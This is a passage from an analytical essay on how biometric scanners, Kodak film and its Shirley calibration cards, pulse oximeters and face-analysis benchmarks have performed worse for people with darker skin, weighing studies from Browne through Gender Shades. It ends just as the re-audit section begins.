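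In *Digital Epidermalization*, Browne (2010) examines what happens when a machine does the looking. A biometric system turns part of a person into code and uses the code to identify that person. Lentin, in *Black sousveillance against 'prototypical whiteness'*, quotes Browne's view that such technologies produce "a truth about the racial body" whatever the person claims. Here Browne draws on the philosopher Lewis Gordon, who wrote that anti-Black racism denies its targets a point of view of their own, leaving them in a world where "all is permitted" against them. Gordon also wrote about white prototypicality, the assumption that a white person is the model of a human being.

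Browne's main case is the removal of a Canadian citizen, Berna Cruz, from the United States to India in 2003. Immigration officers at Chicago's O'Hare airport decided that her passport was a forgery. According to Knowt's *AMCULT Reading*, a set of study notes on the article, they asked her questions including why her name wasn't Singh and what a "toonie" (Canada's two-dollar coin) was. Canadian officials later confirmed that the passport was genuine. The case illustrates Fanon's idea well, because the officers trusted their own picture of a Canadian over her papers and her word. It is much weaker evidence about biometrics, because people made the decision and a fingerprint on file in Canada might have helped her.

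In *Dark Matters* (2015), Browne introduced the term "prototypical whiteness" for the standard she saw in the machines. Greene's *Digital Dark Matters* quotes her description of it as "privileged in enrollment, measurement, and recognition processes". Her claim is therefore broader than Pugliese's, which is about capture. One of her examples comes from a technical paper on software that sorted faces by gender. Its developers reported that it tended to classify Africans as male and East Asians, whom they called "Mongoloids", as female. Better lighting would not necessarily fix this fault, because the software recorded the face and then classified it by the wrong standard.

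Browne also places biometrics in a much longer history. In 1783 British officers in New York compiled the Book of Negroes, a list of some three thousand formerly enslaved people who wanted to leave with the defeated army. It described their bodies, and people who did not qualify for the list could not sail. She also treats the branding of enslaved people as an early biometric technology. In this history officials recorded Black people closely, which is the other half of what Benjamin later called coded exposure. Greene notes that Browne does not claim that face recognition developed directly from the branding iron. He found her chapter on airports the weakest because it moves away from archival sources. The history gives Black travelers good reason to distrust a machine that decides whether they may pass, but it can't show how anyone calibrated the machine.

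The origins of fingerprinting fit Browne's account of surveillance better than her account of the white prototype. Maguire, in *Biopower, racialization and new security technology*, traces the method to colonial India, where the British administrator William Herschel took a contractor's handprint in 1858 to stop him from disowning his signature. The English scientist Francis Galton later compared prints from several peoples and was disappointed to find no pattern peculiar to Black people. In 1902 the zoologist Harris Wilder recommended prints for identifying Chinese and Black people, whose faces, he wrote, lacked individuality "at least to the Caucasian eye". Wilder assumed a white observer identifying people who were not white. "Prototypical whiteness" can therefore mean treating white people as a system's normal operators, as Wilder did, or as its normal users.

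### How good the engineering evidence was

The critics took most of their evidence of failure from engineers. Browne used a 2002 industry handbook by Nanavati, Thieme and Nanavati. According to Knowt's summary of her use of it, face systems more often failed to enroll people with very dark skin because the lighting and cameras suited lighter skin. Fingerprint systems had more trouble with old people, whose prints can be faint; manual workers, whose prints wear down; and people of Asian or Pacific Rim descent, especially women.

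Browne also pointed out that iris scanners stored the eye as a grayscale image with 256 shades, and that dark irises clustered at one end of the scale. If the texture of a pale iris spans 140 shades and that of a dark iris only 30, the software has much less contrast for finding features in the dark one.

An industry handbook is credible on this subject because its writers had little to gain by inventing faults in the products. But remarks like these show the direction of a difference without its size, and they combine several causes. A camera's wrong exposure results from its design, whereas any optical sensor would have difficulty reading a worn fingertip.

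The UK Passport Service measured failure rates when it tested biometrics for a planned national identity card on about 10,000 volunteers. Privacy International's *UK Identity Cards and Social Exclusion* (2005), which argued against the card, gives iris enrollment failure rates of 19 percent for Black participants and 14 percent for East Asian participants. The rate was 22 percent for older participants and 39 percent for disabled participants, compared with 9 to 12 percent for those without disabilities.

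The fingerprint results need more care. Only 2 percent of Black participants could not enroll their prints at all, but 45 percent needed more than one attempt. Statewatch's *UK* (2005) lists "success" rates by ethnic group:

| Group | Fingerprint success |
|---|---|
| Other | 74.91% |
| Asian | 70.90% |
| White | 70.86% |
| Chinese/East Asian | 65.91% |
| Black | 54.70% |

The figure for Black participants is almost exactly what remains after subtracting the 45 percent who had to try again, so these are probably first-attempt rates. If so, about 29 percent of white participants also had to repeat the scan. Participants listed as Asian, which in Britain usually means South Asian, did as well as white participants, and the "Other" group did best. The results are clear evidence that Black participants were at a disadvantage, but a scanner built around white fingers should have worked best for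 white participants. The decimals may also make the differences look more exact than they are, because the minority groups were probably small. According to Finextra's *ID card trial exposes biometric failings*, the detailed research centered on 2,000 people chosen to match the general population, which was more than nine tenths white.

Later evidence on face recognition points to problems with cameras and lighting. A 2019 study from the Biometric Technology Rally, a US test of commercial systems, associated darker skin with slower processing and lower accuracy. Biometric Update's *Fairness in facial recognition hinges on mix of factors including cultural norms* reports that the delays came mainly from trouble finding the face or taking the picture in poor light. Another study, described in Identity Week's *Study urges reappraisal of alleged racial bias in face recognition*, found no good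 evidence that African American and white people differed in failure to enroll. But it used existing photographs, which would leave out anyone a camera had failed to capture. It also found that the groups' pictures met an international quality standard at unequal rates. The two studies suggest that Pugliese was right to look at capture, and that better lighting and cameras can remove much of the problem he found there.

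### A standard body

Some of these failures have no obvious connection with race. In *When Biometrics Fail* (2011), the Canadian scholar Shoshana Magnet attributes them to two false assumptions, that all bodies are alike and that each body stays the same. The second assumption failed in the British trial when the face system did not recognize a woman a few minutes after enrollment because she had tucked her hair behind her ears.

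Magnet includes race in her account, alongside age, disability and work. Din and Magnet, in *Biometric failure* (2025), mention nurses and teachers, who wash their hands a lot, and scanners mounted too high for wheelchair users. They also write that biometrics "succeed even when they fail," because governments can gain from buying a system that doesn't work if the purchase suggests that they are doing something about crime or terrorism.

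Measurements of face recognition fit this wider account. Sirotin (2021) analyzed the scores that 148 commercial systems gave to pairs of pictures of the same person. Scores were higher for lighter faces and lower for older people, people with glasses and people much taller or shorter than average. Height probably matters because each camera is mounted at a particular level. The resulting standard body is light-skinned, but it is also fairly young, of average height and without a disability, and it belongs to someone who doesn't wear glasses or work with rough materials.

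A theory of whiteness alone can't explain all fingerprint scanning failures. Enrollment workers in India's national identity program had trouble recording the prints of manual laborers. Hardly anyone in India is white, and the laborers differed from other applicants because their work had worn down their fingertips. Race can still have an indirect effect. Where employers have kept Black or immigrant workers in manual jobs, a scanner that rejects worn fingertips will reject more of them, even if skin pigment doesn't affect the sensor. To separate these explanations, researchers would have to compare people of different races who are the same age and do the same work. The published British percentages are not based on such a comparison.

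### What happens at the border

Kloppenburg and van der Ploeg objected instead that critics had relied mostly on the technical literature, which describes laboratory tests, to draw conclusions about life outside the laboratory. Magnet, for instance, wrote that people whom the machines cannot read lose basic rights to travel, work, food and housing. Kloppenburg and van der Ploeg called this a big jump, because error rates do not show what officials do when a machine fails.

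Kloppenburg and van der Ploeg first read the engineering literature and found that designers were less oblivious than Pugliese had suggested. Engineers sort users into a "biometric menagerie", in which sheep are people the system recognizes easily and goats are people it keeps rejecting. One 2013 study found that Asian and African American people with brown eyes were especially likely to be goats in iris recognition. Calling someone a goat blames the person's body, but other engineers looked for the fault in the images they had used to develop the software. Kloppenburg and van der Ploeg also took the face recognition programs built in East Asia as evidence that developers can tune a system to people who aren't white.

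One of the two then did two weeks of fieldwork at an Asian airport where paying members passed through automatic gates by looking into an iris scanner. She joined staff on their shifts and interviewed two managers and two technicians. At the enrollment center she watched a Chinese American woman try to register. The program required an image quality of 90 percent, and one scan of her left eye reached 88. The scanner rejected her right eye six times. She held her eyelids apart with her fingers until tears ran down her face, and after several more attempts the system accepted the image. Staff knew that such problems were common among members "with Chinese roots", and had lowered the required quality to 70 percent for the scanners at the gates.

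The second case came from an interview with an officer at a Dutch immigration office. A Somali woman had come about her residence permit, and her fingerprints did not match the record. The officer first suspected that she had damaged her fingertips on purpose ("Somalis do that"), but after inspecting them he decided that she had not. He had her rub her fingers on the oily skin beside her nose, which didn't help. A manager then suggested folding her fingers around the edge of the table to get the pressure right, and the quality of the prints rose from 40 percent to 80.

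Kloppenburg and van der Ploeg concluded from such cases that claims about the "inherent whiteness" of biometrics need adjusting, since the effect of a setting depends on the people who run the system. Their evidence covers only two sites and doesn't show how often staff go to this much trouble. The airport also had a commercial reason to help, because its members had paid a fee and passed a background check. Asylum seekers depend on the goodwill of an officer who may begin by suspecting fraud, and the researchers warn that this makes the outcome arbitrary.

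Their objection refutes the claim that the exclusion is "inherent". If staff can change a threshold from 90 to 70, the exclusion is not a fixed property of the machine. But the story supports Pugliese's more modest claim that settings embody an idea of the normal body, because the staff had to lower a figure set for eyes that open wider than those of many of their customers. Kloppenburg and van der Ploeg accept that hardware and software can contain such norms.

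The norm burdens people even when a workaround succeeds. Both women eventually got through, so a count of failures to enroll would not include them, just as the 2 percent figure from Britain does not show that 45 percent of Black participants had to try again. Workarounds also require staff. Grother's 2026 diagram includes people who prove their identity with a picture from their own phone or tablet, and they have no technician at home to lower the threshold.

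## Film and pulse oximeters calibrated on light skin

Pugliese's claim that makers calibrate capture equipment to whiteness needs evidence for each device. The evidence for color photography is unusually direct, because for about forty years Kodak sent photo labs a picture of a white woman to use for calibration.

### How a lab used the Shirley card

In the early 1950s Kodak sold almost all the color film used in the United States and also printed its customers' pictures. In 1954 the federal government moved to break up this monopoly, and Kodak agreed to let other companies do the printing. Those companies needed a small printer and a way to set it up. In GBH's *How Kodak's Shirley Cards Set Photography's Skin-Tone Standard* (2014), an NPR story, Ray DeMoulin, who ran Kodak's photo technology division, describes a method he calls "almost a foolproof operation." Kodak sent each lab negatives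 of a studio model, Shirley Page, along with its own finished prints of the same pictures. A technician printed the negative and adjusted the machine until the result matched Kodak's print.

Other women sat for later cards, but the trade still called each of them a Shirley. In the early decades the women were all white, and the cards often carried the word "normal". Bob Shanebrook, who wrote a book on how Kodak made film, writes under the name laser in the forum thread *NPR story on Kodak Shirley Negatives* that each set included normal, underexposed and overexposed negatives, with a print of each.

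This is a good way to get consistent prints from hundreds of labs, but a comparison picture reveals errors only in the colors it contains. The card had a gray scale and color patches, so technicians could check dark tones in general. The only skin on it was pale, however, so it would not show whether a printer turned brown skin muddy. One-hour labs then left the printer on the same setting for every customer. As 99% Invisible's *Shirley Cards* explains, these labs sold speed and low prices, and adjusting the printer for a particular face took time.

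But the card can't be the whole explanation. Lorna Roth, a media scholar at Concordia University in Montreal, became interested in the subject in 1995, when a friend complained about a Kodak lab he had bought. She recalls in Revista ZUM's *A Matter of Skin* (2016) that dark skin came out ashen or nearly black whatever settings he tried, and that none of Kodak's documentation mentioned skin tones as something to consider. If no printer setting helped, at least part of the fault lay in the exposure or the film.

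### One exposure for two faces

Film and photographic paper hold detail only within a certain range of brightness, called the dynamic range. Anything below it prints as solid black and anything above it as blank white. Suppose a print can hold a range of 20 to 1. In a class picture, the light from a pale child's face runs from 20 units in the shadows to 80 on the forehead, and the light from a dark-skinned child's face runs from 2 to 16. If the photographer exposes for the pale child, the print holds everything from 4 to 80, and the darker parts of the other child's face turn black. Letting in twice as much light shifts the range to between 2 and 40, which keeps the detail in those shadows but turns the brighter parts of the pale face white. Either face alone would fit within the print's range, but together they span 40 to 1, so no exposure can hold the detail in both.

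Roth found this pattern in American school photographs of the 1950s. Her 2009 article, quoted in Cho's *Darkroom Material*, reports that a photographer could compensate with lighting and experience when the children sat one at a time. In a group photograph, the print kept the detail of the white children's faces but lost that of darker ones, "except for the whites of their eyes and teeth". The problem became more visible as schools integrated.

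Portraits of one person could also fail if the photographer didn't adjust the exposure for each subject. The photographer Ibarionex Perello told 99% Invisible that on picture day at his Los Angeles school in the 1970s, the visiting photographer set one exposure early in the day and used it for every pupil. A reader of the 99% Invisible page remembers an uncle in South Africa who photographed graduation ceremonies with two cameras at each spot, one set for light skin and one for dark.

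Television engineers had similar trouble. According to Roth, a studio for a time had to film the actress Whoopi Goldberg and the pale-skinned interviewer Barbara Walters with separate cameras and merge the pictures electronically to show them in the same shot.

### Why Kodak changed its film

Black parents complained about the school pictures. Roth reports that people at Kodak discussed the complaints, but the company changed its film for other customers. Kodak executives told her that two of the company's biggest professional accounts had prompted the decision in the mid-1960s and 1970s. A chocolate company could not get advertisements that showed the difference between dark, bittersweet and milk chocolate, and furniture makers said that buyers could not tell one wood or stain from another. Kodak also wanted to sell film abroad, including in Japan, where Fuji dominated the market.

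The new films came slowly. A professional film from the early 1980s was meant for weddings, where a white gown beside a black tuxedo poses the same problem as the class picture. There was also a consumer film, Gold Max, which Roth dates to the 1990s and Cho to the late 1970s, so the chronology is uncertain. In 1997 Richard Wien, a Kodak manager, said Gold Max could "photograph the details of a dark horse in low light."

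That phrase has become the best-known part of the story. Roth wrote that she suspected it was Kodak's code for telling customers that the film suited dark skin. TIME's retelling presents her suspicion as fact, stating that the phrase "was code". Nobody has produced a memo or an executive confirming this. Roth was also guessing when she told NPR that Kodak had seen no need to cater to other skin tones because most people who bought cameras in the 1950s were white.

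In Roth's interviews, Kodak's people remembered chocolate and furniture as the reasons for the change. 99% Invisible reports that Earl Kage, who had managed Kodak's research studios, said the company had never considered that a wider dynamic range would also improve pictures of dark skin. This is good evidence for the kind of default Benjamin describes, which does not require anyone to wish harm. Roth thinks the designers had little awareness of race in their work and doubts that they were racists. But her account depends on the memories of a few executives, some speaking decades later, and people tend to remember events as neater than they were.

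At least one colleague remembers it differently. Jim Lyon, who joined Kodak's research laboratories in the 1970s, told NPR that he began using Black models heavily in film tests because it "seemed like this is the right thing to do", and that the practice caught on quickly. In the forum thread, a member called Photo Engineer says that "we" used pictures of three models with different flesh tones internally. Perhaps the chocolate makers got the project funded and people like Lyon then influenced what the film could do. The published interviews aren't enough to determine how much each contributed.

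### How far physics explains the film

Photographers sometimes reply that the controversy is a misunderstanding of optics. In *Several years ago Vox came out with a video*, a blog post about a popular video on the Shirley cards, one photographer writes, "Dark skin reflects less light than light skin. That's physics." He had just photographed models with pale and dark skin on the same film, measuring the light from each face separately, and was happy with the results. He also points out that many of the pictures in the video were taken on Kodachrome, a slide film that labs generally did not print, so the cards had no bearing on them.

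He is right that skill could overcome a great deal. Gordon Parks made superb photographs of Black Americans with the materials of the time, and Roy DeCarava made art of dark, low-toned prints. But measuring each face separately only helps when the faces are in separate frames. It also places the burden on the photographer, though Kodak had built its business on promising customers that they need only press the button.

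Another reader of 99% Invisible argues that camera makers reasonably designed light meters to aim for a middle gray, because cameras have to photograph beaches and streets as well as people. Such a meter makes white sand and very light skin too dark, and night scenes and very dark skin too bright. This account of meters is fair and has nothing to do with race, but it doesn't fit the complaints. If a dark face fills the meter's view, the picture should come out too bright, whereas Black families complained of faces lost in shadow.

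No technical limit prevented Kodak from making a second reference card with a dark-skinned model in 1954, which would have taken one more studio session. Kodak produced cards with African, Asian and white women in 1996 and 1997, and Roth remarks that even then all three had rather pale complexions. It is harder to judge whether Kodak could have improved the film sooner. Its chemists widened the film's range once important customers asked, so the earlier range was not a physical limit, but it is unclear from the interviews whether they could have done this twenty years earlier. A wider range also reduces the contrast between neighboring tones, because more tones have to fit on the same paper.

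Engineers elsewhere found workarounds when they had a reason to. In the early 1990s, a team at the Dutch company Philips built a prototype television camera with two memory settings for skin, one for darker tones and one for lighter. Polaroid's ID-2 camera, which the South African government used for the passbooks that restricted Black people's movements, could give an extra burst of light for dark faces.

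Digital cameras have a wider range than the old consumer films, but the switch from film did not end the problem. In 2009 customers found that a Hewlett-Packard webcam designed to follow the user's face followed light-skinned people but not darker-skinned ones. HP explained that its software relied on the contrast between the eyes and the upper cheeks and nose, and could fail to detect it when too little light fell on the face. That is probably true, but badly lit rooms are a normal place to use a webcam. Roth blames the choice of test subjects. As with the soap dispenser, this is the most likely explanation, but she gives no information about who tested the camera.

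### How a pulse oximeter works out its reading

A bad pulse oximeter reading can do more harm than a bad photograph because it can delay treatment. The device clips onto a fingertip and estimates oxygen saturation, the percentage of hemoglobin in arterial blood carrying oxygen. Hemoglobin without oxygen absorbs much more red light than hemoglobin with it, but somewhat less near-infrared light. The device therefore sends both kinds of light through the finger and measures how much of each comes out.

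Most of the light is lost in skin, bone and other tissue, so the device uses the pulse to isolate the effect of arterial blood. Each heartbeat pushes a little extra arterial blood into the finger, which slightly dims the light coming through. If light of brightness *L* enters, a fraction *k* gets past everything except the arterial blood, and that blood forms a layer of thickness *d* with absorption *μ*, then the light that comes out is *L* × *k* × *e*^(−*μd*). When the layer thickens by a small amount *Δd*, the light falls by a fraction of about *μΔd*, which does not depend on *L* or *k*.

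Engineers call the size of the dip AC and the steady level DC, and the device calculates

*R* = (AC of red ÷ DC of red) ÷ (AC of infrared ÷ DC of infrared).

Since *Δd* also cancels, *R* is the blood's absorption of red light divided by its absorption of infrared. The more oxygen the blood carries, the less red light it absorbs and the lower *R* is.

Light scatters in all directions in a real finger, so this formula gives inaccurate saturations. Manufacturers therefore find the relationship between *R* and saturation by experiment. Volunteers breathe air with less and less oxygen while researchers draw arterial blood, measure its saturation in a laboratory machine, and record the value of *R* at the time of each draw. Manufacturers then fit a curve to these points and store it in the device. Textbooks often approximate the curve with a straight line, saturation = 110 − 25*R*.

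A patient with light skin and a true saturation of 90 percent might have a steady infrared signal of 2,000 units with a pulse of 40, which is 2 percent of the steady signal. The steady red signal might be 1,000 units with a pulse of 16, or 1.6 percent. *R* is then 1.6 ÷ 2 = 0.80, and the device correctly shows 110 − 20 = 90 percent.

If a patient with dark skin has the same blood, and melanin blocks half the red light, the steady signal falls to 500. If the pulse also falls by half, to 8, it is still 1.6 percent of the steady signal and the device still shows 90. In theory, pigment shouldn't matter, because it is part of *k*. But if the pulse falls slightly further, to 6.8, the red figure becomes 1.36 percent, *R* becomes 0.68, and the device shows 93. The extra loss of 1.2 units is only about a quarter of one percent of the red light. During the Covid-19 pandemic, the National Health Service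 in England lent oximeters to patients at home and told them to go to an emergency department if the reading was 92 percent or below, so this patient would have stayed at home.

Experiments on live pigs suggest that something like this happens. *Characterizing the influence of skin pigmentation on pulse oximetry* reports that pigment makes the absorption of red light respond less to changes in oxygen, which weakens the device's output. A likely reason is that the red light-emitting diode gives off a band of wavelengths instead of one. Melanin absorbs more of the shorter wavelengths, so the light that reaches the blood is a slightly different color from the one the makers assumed.

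### How often low oxygen stays hidden

Doctors had published reports of the problem by the late 1980s, but it got little attention until December 2020, when Michael Sjoding and colleagues at the University of Michigan compared oximeter readings in hospital records with arterial blood samples taken at nearly the same time. *A review of the effect of skin pigmentation on pulse oximeter accuracy* reports that the study included 8,675 white and 1,326 Black patients, all in intensive care or receiving oxygen. Sjoding's team counted how often the blood sample showed oxygen saturation below 88 percent when the oximeter read 92 to 96 percent, a range most doctors would find acceptable. In the Michigan patients, this happened in about 12 percent of the readings from Black patients and about 4 percent of those from white patients.

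The study is large, but it relied on race as recorded by the hospital, which is a poor guide to skin pigment. Another study in the same review compared four groups in intensive care and found hidden low oxygen in 21.5 percent of Black patients, 10.2 percent of white patients, 9.2 percent of Asian patients and 8.6 percent of Hispanic patients. The groups were small, with only 51 Black patients, but Asian and Hispanic patients did no worse than white patients, which is what one would expect if the oximeter's error depends on how dark a patient's skin is and not on whether the patient is white.

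Other studies found no effect. In *Effect of skin tone on the accuracy of the estimation of arterial*, a systematic review, nine of 18 prospective clinical studies reported no inaccuracy related to skin tone. This evidence is weakened by the largest of them, which enrolled 400 patients in Australia and New Zealand, only one of whom had dark skin. *Performance of pulse oximeters as a function of race* provides stronger evidence. It covered 579 patients whose skin color had been graded, and found no clinically significant link between that grade and the size of the error. However, the average error can seem harmless even when the rate of missed cases of low oxygen differs greatly between skin tones.

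The best study so far, *The impact of skin tone on performance of pulse oximeters* (Martin, Doidge and colleagues, 2026), tested five models from the English home scheme on 903 patients in 24 intensive care units. The researchers deliberately recruited more people with dark skin and measured skin color with an instrument instead of judging it by eye. At the same true saturation, the devices read only 0.6 to 1.5 percentage points higher on dark skin than on light. But when true saturation was 92 percent or lower, they showed more than 94 percent in 7.6 to 62.2 percent of cases in dark-skinned patients, depending on the model, compared with 1.2 to 26.9 percent in light-skinned patients.

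A small shift in the average reading can greatly increase the share of readings that are well above the true value, because oximeters are noisy. If readings for patients with a true saturation of 91 percent follow a bell curve with an average of 91.5 and a standard deviation of 2 points, about 11 percent of them will be above 94. If the average rises by 1.5 points, to 93, about 31 percent will be.

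Martin and colleagues also warn against saying that oximeters simply work worse on dark skin. All five models read too low when saturation was high, so the higher readings on dark skin could be closer to the truth at those levels. Dark-skinned patients also had fewer false alarms. The devices made errors on light skin too, and the worst of them missed more than a quarter of light-skinned patients' low readings. The patients were critically ill, and poor circulation in their fingers may have made the errors larger than they would be at home. The results apply to cheap fingertip models and can't be applied to hospital monitors.

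A study from the Boston hospital group Mass General Brigham extends the problem to sleep apnea, in which breathing repeatedly falters during sleep. Clinics often count a pause in airflow only if blood oxygen also falls by a set amount. According to *Pulse oximetry may miss sleep apnea in Black patients* (2026), this rule picked up roughly 20 percent fewer of the breathing events seen in airflow among Black participants than among white ones. An oximeter that responds too weakly to changes in oxygen, as in the pig experiments, would make every dip look shallower. One that always read two points too high would not, because the error would cancel out when one reading is subtracted from another. The groups might also differ in how far their oxygen really falls, and oximeter readings alone cannot distinguish such a difference from measurement error.

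The consequences for treatment are less certain than the measurement error, because most of the evidence comes from hospital records. *Skin tone corrected pulse oximetry models* summarizes research linking the error to less supplemental oxygen, later diagnosis and treatment of Covid-19, and higher rates of organ failure and death. Patients whose low oxygen the device missed may already have been sicker, so the error may not explain all of their deaths. The effect on treatment decisions is easier to believe, since doctors and guidelines use the reading to decide who gets oxygen.

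### Whether another oximeter was possible

Calibrating pulse oximeters on a mixed group instead of white volunteers would only partly fix the fault. Suppose a device reads 1.5 points higher on dark skin than on light at the same saturation. A calibration curve that is right for light-skinned patients will then be 1.5 points too high for dark-skinned ones. A curve fitted only to dark-skinned volunteers would read 1.5 points too low on light skin and send healthy people to hospital. A curve fitted to a mixed group would read too high on dark skin and too low on light skin, though by less in each case. The choice of volunteers determines which patients get inaccurate readings, but removing the error takes different hardware or a way of allowing for each patient's pigment.

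A prototype oximeter uses lasers instead of light-emitting diodes. Lasers emit a much narrower band of wavelengths, so melanin changes the color of the light less before it reaches the blood. In *Laser-based pulse oximetry eliminates pigmentation effects on oxygen saturation measurements*, a pilot study, ordinary oximeters read progressively higher on dark skin as oxygen fell, while a laser oximeter showed almost no difference. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has not approved the prototype for clinical use, and a pilot study can't show that a hospital could buy and maintain thousands of them.

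Physics is a better explanation for the error in pulse oximeters than for the bias of the Shirley card. Melanin absorbs red light, and the first manufacturers may have had no practical alternative to diodes. But for more than three decades after doctors reported the error, the industry could have measured it and sold the devices with a warning.

### What regulators ask for

The international standard for oximeters requires tests on only ten people and does not specify their skin color. The FDA's 2013 guidance recommended including at least two people with dark skin, or 15 percent of the group if that was more. Few manufacturers reported doing so. Sleep Review's *Few manufacturers test pulse oximeters skin tone bias* describes a search of the summaries that the FDA publishes when it clears a device. Only 25 percent of those published since 2016 contained any word relating to race, ethnicity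 or skin color, up from 4.1 percent before the guidance. A company might have tested a mixed group without mentioning it, but a hospital choosing a device would have no way of knowing.

After Sjoding's study, the FDA issued a safety warning in 2021, held expert meetings in 2022 and 2024, and paid for two studies of its own, according to the FDA's *Pulse Oximeters*. On January 7, 2025, it published new draft guidance that recommends testing each device on at least 150 people across the range of skin tones, taking 20 to 24 pairs of readings from each person, and checking whether the average error changes with skin color. MedTech Dive reports that the draft also recommends a prominent label statement for devices shown to perform comparably across skin tones.

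Martin and colleagues think the draft is still too lenient. It would allow average error to differ by up to 1.5 points across a range of skin tones slightly wider than the one they compared. Average error differed by about that much in the worst of their five devices, and some of the five missed many more cases of low oxygen in dark-skinned patients. In a commentary summarized in Medical Brief's *Shortcomings of new FDA pulse oximetry guidelines*, Michael Lipnick and other specialists called the draft a great step forward but warned that it could cause unintended harm unless the agency refined it.

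Nearly two years later, the FDA has not finished the oximeter guidance. Its *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026* listed it only as "under construction". *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) reports that the FDA has moved the final version up to its second tier of priorities for fiscal 2027, which means it will publish the guidance if resources permit. Even if published, the recommendations will not be legally binding.

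Manufacturers have started to advertise their oximeters' performance across skin tones, which the guidance would test. Medtronic has clearance for a processor designed for "more consistent" readings across skin tones, and Philips received clearance for a new finger sensor in July 2026. *Philips Earns FDA 510(k) Clearance for Next-Generation Reusable SpO₂ Clip Sensor* (Pennic, 2026) gives the sensor's accuracy across diverse skin tones as 1.6 percent. That figure is the root mean square error, the industry's usual measure, which is based on the average of the squared errors. Squaring removes the sign, so a reading two points too high counts the same as one two points too low, although only the first hides a patient's low oxygen. In Martin's study, this measure showed no clear pattern by skin tone, even for the devices that missed low oxygen in the most dark-skinned patients.

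## Face datasets and benchmarks made up mostly of light-skinned people

As with oximeters, a single accuracy figure for face software can hide a high error rate for one group, and how much it hides depends on the mix of faces in the test. Suppose a developer tests a program on 800 lighter-skinned faces and 200 darker-skinned ones. The program gets 8 of the lighter faces wrong (1 percent) and 42 of the darker ones (21 percent), for an overall error rate of 5 percent. On a test with 500 faces of each kind, the same program would get 5 lighter faces and 105 darker ones wrong, for an overall error rate of 11 percent.

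The 5 percent error rate is a fair forecast for a market in which four fifths of the customers have light skin. But if the developer treats it as a property of the program, a buyer in Lagos expects 5 percent and gets something closer to 21. On a balanced test, poor performance on darker faces raises the overall error rate more, but the resulting 11 percent is still an average that fits neither group. Only a disaggregated evaluation, which reports a separate error rate for each group, shows the 21 percent rate for darker faces.

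### A white mask and the coded gaze

As a graduate student at the MIT Media Lab, the computer scientist Joy Buolamwini was building a mirror that would lay a digital image over the viewer's reflection. The software meant to track her face through a webcam did not detect it until she put on a plain white mask. She had had similar trouble as an undergraduate, when she used her lighter-skinned roommate's face to finish programming a robot that played peekaboo. Later, at a start-up in Hong Kong, a demonstration robot detected everyone in her group except her. Its developers had used the same off-the-shelf software as she had.

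Buolamwini calls this algorithmic bias the coded gaze, meaning that the priorities and prejudices of people with the power to build technology become part of how it works. The phrase recalls the white gaze that Fanon felt when fellow passengers on the train singled him out, although Buolamwini's problem was that the webcam software did not detect her.

The mask is a vivid demonstration but weak evidence of what caused the failure, because it differs from a human face in shape and contrast as well as color. A test of one person with one camera also can't separate the effects of her skin, the lighting and the software. The episode in Hong Kong is better evidence of how a default spreads, because it shows that a fault in one widely used piece of software can end up in products on two continents whose makers never chose to exclude anyone.

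### Who was in the benchmarks

Timnit Gebru, then at Microsoft Research, worked with Buolamwini to measure the problem behind the anecdote. Their paper, *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018), began with the benchmarks that developers used to compare their programs. One was Labeled Faces in the Wild, a collection of celebrity photographs that had long been the field's gold standard. The paper cites an estimate that 77.5 percent of the people in it were male and 83.5 percent were white. A face recognition program had scored 97.35 percent on this benchmark, but its developers did not break the result down by race. The program could have failed on about 16 percent of the people who weren't white and still earned that score, if it made no errors on white people.

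Buolamwini and Gebru labeled the faces in two newer benchmarks by skin type, using the Fitzpatrick scale, which dermatologists use to judge the risk of skin cancer. It runs from type I, the palest, to type VI, the darkest. Thomas Fitzpatrick's first version, from 1975, had four types, all for white patients, and he added brown and black skin later. Buolamwini and Gebru acknowledged that the scale is skewed toward light skin and coarse for everyone else. They still preferred it to racial labels, because people who identify as Black in the United States have many skin tones and racial categories vary between countries.

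They counted types I to III as lighter and IV to VI as darker. In IJB-A, a benchmark the US government had released as geographically diverse, 79.6 percent of the 500 public figures had lighter skin. Only 22 were darker-skinned women, so a single extra mistake changes that group's error rate by about 4.5 percentage points. In the other benchmark, Adience, 86.2 percent of the people had lighter skin.

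The usual way of collecting faces helps to explain such figures. Researchers ran a face detector over a large store of online photographs and kept whatever it found. Faces the detector missed never entered the dataset, so later programs tested on it could miss similar faces without scoring lower. IJB-A avoided this problem by not using a detector, but it still drew on public figures, and four fifths of the people in it were light-skinned.

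### What *Gender Shades* found

Buolamwini and Gebru then made their own benchmark from the official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament. They chose Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden, where many members were women and most people had either very dark or very light skin. A dermatologist assigned the final skin-type labels. Of the people in the set, 46.4 percent had darker skin and 44.6 percent were women.

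In April and May 2017 they sent the portraits to commercial programs from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++ that labeled faces as male or female. The table gives the percentage of faces in each group that the programs mislabeled.

| Program | Darker women | Darker men | Lighter women | Lighter men | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8 | 6.0 | 1.7 | 0.0 | 6.3 |
| Face++ | 34.5 | 0.7 | 6.0 | 0.8 | 10.0 |
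| IBM | 34.7 | 12.0 | 7.1 | 0.3 | 12.1 |

The widest gap in error rates within one program was IBM's, at 34.4 percentage points. Writers often quote the result as 34.7 percent against 0.8 percent, but that compares IBM's error rate on darker-skinned women with Face++'s on lighter-skinned men. For darker-skinned women, IBM's program was not much better than a coin toss, which would have been wrong half the time.

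Most of this would not have shown up on the old benchmarks. If IBM's program had made errors at these rates on a set with IJB-A's mix of people, its overall error rate would have been about 5 percent instead of 12. Darker-skinned women made up 21.3 percent of the new benchmark but accounted for 61 to 72 percent of each program's mistakes.

The results fit a light-skinned default better than a specifically white one. Skin types I to III include many East Asians, and Face++, whose developers worked in China, did almost as badly on darker women as IBM. Face++ also did as well on darker men as on lighter men, so dark skin alone cannot explain its errors. They were concentrated among darker women, a pattern that results broken down only by skin type or only by gender would have obscured.

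*Gender Shades* also does not establish why the programs failed. Buolamwini and Gebru measured two benchmarks, IJB-A and Adience, but not the programs' training data, which they reported that none of the companies disclosed. The obvious explanation is that the companies trained the programs on the same sort of faces that filled the benchmarks. Some later papers treat this as a finding. *Understanding Gender and Racial Disparities in Image Recognition Models* (2021), for example, states that the datasets used to train the three programs were overwhelmingly light-skinned. The explanation is plausible, and what the companies did next made it more plausible.

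### The re-audit

Buolamwini and Gebru sent the companies their results in December 2017, two months before publication. IBM released a new version of its program after 66 days, and Microsoft and Face++ after about six months. In August 2018 Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini ran the parliamentary portraits through the new versions and through programs from two companies the first study had not covered, Amazon and the smaller Kairos.

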